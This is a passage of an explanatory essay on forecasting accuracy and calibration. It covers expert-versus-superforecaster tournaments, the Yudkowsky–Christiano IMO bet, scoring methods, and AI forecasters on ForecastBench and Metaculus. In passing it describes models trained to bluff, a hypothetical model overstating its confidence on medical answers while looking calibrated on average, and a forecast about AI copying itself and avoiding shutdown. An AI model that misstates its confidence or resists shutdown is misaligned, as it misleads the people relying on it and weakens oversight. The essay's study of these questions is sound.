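| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. In each row, the experts' probability is between two and four times the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, we could multiply those ratios to get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But AI benchmarks tend to rise together, and if the four results amount to one surprise, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

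The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general enthusiasm for technology among the experts would explain why they came closer on AI and missed by more on climate, but two subjects are too few to test the idea.

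Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, and "no change" is hard to beat on such questions.

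Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing one group over the other did. Even the median did not beat trend extrapolation.

### The Olympiad bet

The Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed little about progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was far beyond any system. If the set had included one more hard problem, the same models would probably have missed gold, and the forecasters who gave gold a 2.3% chance would have looked sensible.

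Two well-known figures in AI safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, had staked some of their reputation on this event. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong, expects AI to advance in abrupt jumps, while Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a smoother course. They had argued about this at length and wanted a prediction on which they differed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's post from early 2022, records that he gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should get "1 bit of epistemic credit" if Yudkowsky won.

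One bit is a factor of two. To see where it comes from, divide the probabilities that the two men gave to what happened:

gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2

no gold: 0.84 / 0.92 ≈ 0.91

Someone who had thought the two equally reliable on such matters should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or 67% to 33%. If there had been no gold medal, they would have moved only to about 52% for Christiano. Yudkowsky's 16% was a lower limit, so the ratio could be somewhat higher, but he too thought gold would probably not happen. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about seven independent wins of this size, and it would be hard to find that many independent tests of how abruptly AI progresses.

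Both men wanted a clear test, but the wording of the deadline caused trouble. On the page for Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano explained that they had discussed "the end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO" at different times. He had put the probability below 4% early in the conversation, then raised it to 8% after looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs.

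Bets like this are common among rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong, and among effective altruists. Many of them think a careful thinker should practise and demonstrate good calibration. Alexander, for example, spent years publishing predictions with probabilities and later grading himself. One reason to use numbers is that words such as "likely" can fit almost any outcome. In the interview with Karger, Rodriguez said that before the tournament she couldn't tell whether people who called AI risk "high" meant 2% or 40%. Forecasters who publish numbers also risk embarrassment, which discourages exaggeration. Effective altruists also often use probabilities to compare causes, multiplying the chance of a harm by its size.

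*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet arranged on Twitter with Michael Vassar, in which Zvi would adjudicate any dispute. It asks readers how winning such a bet could change people's minds. Given the arithmetic above, a single win usually shouldn't change them much.

### Can a one-off event have a probability?

Some critics think that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI do more harm than good. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), which considers three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count how often something has happened in similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but extinction by AI has no similar cases. The second is to calculate it from a physical model, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody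 has such a model of AI. The third is personal judgment, which deserves trust if the person has a good record on comparable questions. No one has such a record for extinction, and the usual scores barely penalize errors in very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates and should prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of them.

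The tournament provided some support for them. The organisers also surveyed the public, and when they asked about extinction in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, the estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. Replying to a comment about this, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said superforecasters and experts were probably less susceptible, since they are used to probabilities or had already thought about the risk. That is plausible, but the tournament did not test it. If the wording changed the experts' estimates by a factor only a hundredth as large, their 3% would still change by a factor of ten thousand.

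*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) already used the tournament's forecasts to weigh the benefits of faster science against the risk of engineered pandemics. It treated them as the "gold standard" for its risk estimates but stressed that they might be wrong. Karger advised modellers to add more uncertainty to such inputs.

Alexander defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). People already express degrees of belief about such events with phrases like "a slim chance", he argues, and a number expresses the same belief more precisely. Giving a number need not imply much knowledge, since someone can say 50% both about a coin they have tested a thousand times and about a question they know nothing about. Every election is in some sense unique, yet forecasters who give probabilities for many different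 kinds of events can turn out to be well calibrated over the whole set.

In this dispute the two sides are partly answering different questions.

Alexander is right that a probability for a one-off event can be meaningful, and a long record of such forecasts can show that a person's probabilities deserve attention. But Narayanan and Kapoor object that the probabilities given for extinction are unreliable. A good record on elections is evidence against their objection only if skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting extinction.

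### Does short-range skill carry over?

The tournament's organisers compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with that person's estimates of long-run risk. If the most accurate people had given clearly higher or lower estimates than the rest, that would have been some reason to move towards their view. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero for every risk, none statistically significant.

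This means nobody can cite the tournament's accuracy scores in favour of either 0.38% or 3%. Short-range skill may still be relevant, because 38 questions, some with shared causes, give only a rough measure of anyone's accuracy, and rough measurement pulls correlations towards zero.

More short-range questions might not help much, because people who disagree about 2100 often agree about the next few years, and identical forecasts get the same score. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

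A follow-up project tried to find questions that would separate the two sides. Its 22 participants, half worried about AI and half sceptical, each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Each side said how it would change its estimate if various things happened by 2030. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the answer to the best single question could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance.

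The two groups were much closer about the long run. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come, and events before 2030 can give only partial evidence about that.

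The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The results will test forecasts over eight years, which is only about a tenth of the time to 2100.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Since bonuses for being right in 2100 would motivate nobody, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the basic method:

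1. Organisers recruit forecasters with good records and assign them at random to separate teams.
2. Each team predicts the median forecast of another team, which it cannot see.
3. Once both teams have answered, the organisers score each by how close its prediction came.

A team that knows only that the other team's members are skilled and conscientious should do best by working out what a careful person would conclude. That is roughly the same work as forecasting the event itself, and the feedback arrives within days. The method fails if the teams can collude, or if everyone expects everyone else to make a lazy guess such as 50%, so the rules have to discourage both.

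There is some evidence that rewarding people for predicting superforecasters' answers works on short-range questions. Karger described an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, divided into three groups of 500. One group simply gave forecasts, another was paid for accuracy, and the third was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group.

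In the tournament, participants gave their own estimates and predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. The people who predicted others best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, although the expert figure comes from only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts on these predictions only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group whose members have often discussed forecasting with each other, so they may have predicted each other well without being more accurate about the world.

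Reciprocal scoring can also reward a shared error. If the organisers had used it for the Olympiad question, the best prediction of the superforecasters' median would have been 2.3%, and someone who correctly saw that gold was far more likely would have gained nothing by saying so. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which helps anyone whose views are typical of the group they are predicting. Giving extra weight to those with high scores may then just pull the result towards the majority view.

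A forecast of opinions is easily confused with a forecast of events, as happened with LEAP, the institute's later panel of AI experts. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked panellists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each best matched what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23% while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it. An expert who saw a 23% chance that progress would be so fast that everyone chose "rapid", and expected no one to choose it otherwise, would give the same answer.

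### Combining the forecasts

A group's forecast also depends on how analysts combine its members' numbers. If five people put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%, their median is 0.4% and their average is 4.7%. Raising the two highest estimates would not change the median, but the 20% estimate alone contributes 4 percentage points of the average. Averaging may still be reasonable, since the person who said 20% may know something the others don't.

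Forecasting teams often go a step further and extremize the result, pushing it away from 50%. A common formula turns a combined probability *p* into

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

where *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes about 84%, and a 10% risk becomes about 1.2%. The tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 would fall from 3% to about 0.1% for experts and from 0.38% to about 0.0015% for superforecasters. The experts' figure would then be about 66 times the superforecasters', up from eight times.

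Forecasts are extremized because each forecaster may hold only part of the evidence. If two people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that lowers their estimate to 10%, someone with both pieces should estimate about 1.2%, which is what the formula gives. But if both read the same article, the combined estimate should stay at 10%. The tournament's participants spent months sharing their arguments, so they had less separate evidence to combine.

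The starting point matters even more. Suppose the two people began at 1%, and each found separate evidence that raised their estimate to 10%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 11. Someone with both pieces should multiply the original odds by 121, which gives a probability of 55%. Two forecasts of 10% can therefore justify a combined forecast of 1.2%, 10% or 55%, depending on what the forecasters knew and where they started.

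Analysts can choose *a* for ordinary questions by checking which value would have given the best scores in the past, but they can't do this for extinction because no questions about it have resolved.

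## Calibration of language models and of their forecasts

Researchers can put thousands of questions to a language model in an afternoon, so a shortage of resolved questions is less of a problem than it is in judging most human forecasters. A model computes probabilities internally as it produces each word, can state its confidence in an answer ("90% sure"), and can forecast events that have not happened yet. It may be well calibrated in one of these respects but not in another.

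### Probabilities inside the network

A neural network that chooses between several answers first computes a raw score for each. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Researchers usually summarise the calibration of these probabilities as the expected calibration error. This is the average distance from the diagonal on a reliability diagram of the network's chosen answers, with larger bins counting for more. Suppose a network answers 100 yes-or-no questions:

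| Probability given | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points. Like any pure measure of calibration, it does not account for discrimination.

Temperature scaling is a simple repair that divides all the raw scores by a constant *T* before softmax. Researchers choose the *T* that gives the best logarithmic score on questions the network was not trained on. With two possible answers, a probability of 90% means that the raw scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. If *T* is 2, the difference shrinks to 1.1 and the 90% becomes 75%. Likewise, 60% becomes 55%, so the overconfidence in the table disappears. The order of the scores stays the same, so the network still gives the same answers.

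In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported that image classifiers had become far more accurate since the 1990s but also more overconfident. Fitting a single constant cut one classifier's expected calibration error from about 17% to about 1%.

Language models are better calibrated after their first stage of training than after later training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word of a text and is penalised by the logarithmic score, which is proper, so accurate probabilities earn the best expected score. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the expected calibration error at this stage at 0.7 percentage points on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. After OpenAI trained the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, the error was 7.4 points. Such ratings reward answers that people like, whether or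 not the model's probabilities are accurate. Much of the lost calibration may be easy to recover. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that a temperature of 2.5 largely restored the calibration of an Anthropic model trained on human feedback.

These figures are hard to update for current models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually settles the answer before the model states it, so the probability of the final word is close to 100%, even if the reasoning had a good chance of going wrong. Running the model many times and counting how often it reaches the same answer is more informative, though a model can also make the same mistake every time.

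### Confidence in words

It is simpler to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right and score that number like any other forecast. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was often better calibrated than their internal probabilities, though still not well calibrated. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that the models they tested were overconfident and mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five.

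The probability a model states also depends on how one asks for it. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 news articles about questions from Metaculus. The model's Brier score was 0.135 when she asked for a forecast directly and 0.199 when she asked for a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome. It is not obvious that either set of forecasts reflects the model's real confidence.

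Training can make a model's stated confidence better or worse calibrated. Developers often give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this teaches models to bluff, and that most benchmarks encourage it too. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and deducting three points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

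Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a proper scoring rule instead. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward works out at *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model does best by setting *q* equal to *p*, and by choosing the answer with the highest *p*.

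Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic score would create the same problem even with the point for correctness. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence would earn zero. In the experiments, training that rewarded only correct answers made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it without reducing accuracy.

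A model can be well calibrated on average without being honest. Suppose it states 80% confidence in 50 answers about medicine and 50 about geography, and gets 30 of the first and all 50 of the second right. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but a patient who relies on its medical answers is being misled. Checking each subject separately would expose this problem, but would miss a model that had learned how often it is right about medicine and repeated that figure even when its reasoning about the case in hand was shaky. If a model is calibrated on 10,000 ordinary questions, overstating its confidence on ten important ones will hardly change the average. An honest report of confidence has to reflect whatever evidence the model has about the particular answer, and a reliability diagram cannot show whether it does.

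### ForecastBench

Forecasts of future events are a useful test because the model cannot have seen the answers in training. The Forecasting Research Institute uses them in ForecastBench, a running comparison of language models with people. In the original design (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024), the organisers released 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some were "market questions" taken from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Others were "dataset questions" generated from regularly updated statistics, for example whether the number of protests in Niger would rise by at least 10%. Forecasters answered each dataset question at eight horizons, from a week to ten years.

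For the first round, the institute also put 200 of the questions to superforecasters and members of the public. The best of the 17 models was only about as accurate as the public, and clearly less accurate than the superforecasters' median forecast.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute tested the hypothesis that this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, which means that if they were, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.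 These results don't prove that there is no difference, and the institute described them as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey published in February, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert expected it by 2030. AI systems matched the superforecasters within five months of the survey's publication, which was quick, although matching them is easier than beating them.

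Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters to governments and companies. Its main objection is still sound, because the superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute adjusts for each question's difficulty and acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

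### What the market price contributes

On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, so a system can score fairly well by repeating it. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the benchmark's organisers found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

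In *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis, the pseudonymous author Dominus (2026) tested which entries had forecast better than the market price. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 were significantly worse. None was reliably better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, which is necessary because some entries will beat the market by luck. The Cassi system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) came close. Others had singled out both before the analysis, so there is a case for judging them without the correction.

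The count of 442 is a little harsh. The test used the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the forecasters had seen one that was ten days older and less accurate. An entry that copied the price it saw would therefore have lost to the market too. Dominus also calculated what such a copier would score on ForecastBench's index, on which always saying 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight 100:

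| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did barely better than chance. When given the price, they scored lower than they would have by copying it. Even by this more lenient standard, three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than copying the price.

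Copying would also spoil any test of calibration. A system that repeats the prices of a well-calibrated market will be well calibrated because of the traders' judgment, not its own.

Combining a system's forecasts with market prices can show whether the system adds information that the market lacks. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater, tried this with their own system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. They report in *AIA Forecaster* that the system was slightly less accurate than the market, but that the combination beat the market alone. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, reports a system that beat the market price by itself, by 3.7 points on the same kind of index. Both results come from backtests, in which a system forecasts past events with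 filters meant to keep later news out of its searches. Murphy's audit found that about 1.5% of the later information still got through.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison. In each season of its tournament, AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same new questions, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combines their forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

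100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages so far:

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
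| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of 1%. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the bots could be somewhat ahead or behind. Individual Pros still took the top four places. They also took six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

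The result depends heavily on which bots are included. A combination of all 274 scored −12.08, so the summer's near tie is weak evidence of how well an ordinary bot forecasts.

### How well calibrated the forecasts are

None of these headline results shows whether the systems are calibrated, because the Metaculus score, like the Brier score, combines calibration with discrimination. A superforecaster quoted by Good Judgment expected that "excellent calibration" and knowing when not to be confident would be among the hardest things for AI to master.

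The direction of the error seems to have changed over time. Lu notes that models of the GPT-3 generation often did worse than always forecasting 50%, because they tended to give very high and very low probabilities. Alur and colleagues found that the models they used in 2025 gave forecasts too close to 50%, so an event that deserved 85% might get 60%. They suspect that training on human feedback caused this.

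They corrected the forecasts with Platt scaling, a statistical adjustment applied after a forecast is made. The form they used is the same as the extremizing formula in the previous section, with *a* set to √3, or about 1.73. It is also the same as temperature scaling with *T* at about 0.58, which moves probabilities away from 50% because *T* is below 1. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and one of 80% becomes 92%.

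On questions from ForecastBench, this lowered the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The correction keeps the forecasts in the same order and so leaves discrimination unchanged, which means the whole improvement of 0.0064 must have come from reducing the calibration error. That error is an average of squared gaps between forecast and frequency, so the typical gap before the correction was at least √0.0064, or 8 percentage points. Metaculus got a larger gain, 0.016, when it recalibrated bots' yes-or-no forecasts from two of its earlier tournaments, which by the same reasoning implies a typical gap of at least 13 points.

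Superforecasters' forecasts improved too. The best value of *a* for their median was 1.72, almost the same value that Alur and colleagues had chosen for their system. A fair comparison should therefore correct both the system's forecasts and the superforecasters', or neither.

A correction that works on one system or set of questions may not work on another. When Alur and colleagues fitted theirs to a different collection of questions, little more than half of the gain remained. Recalibration made no significant difference to Murphy's full system on ForecastBench. On a smaller set of Metaculus questions, he got better results by pulling its forecasts towards 50%. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville also finds that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident, though he now thinks they are close to the best human forecasters. He works with Preseen, a company that builds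 AI forecasters.

The systems may also do worse on other kinds of question. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to think that AI is still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. AI forecasters have also made the same underestimates of the speed of AI progress as human forecasters.
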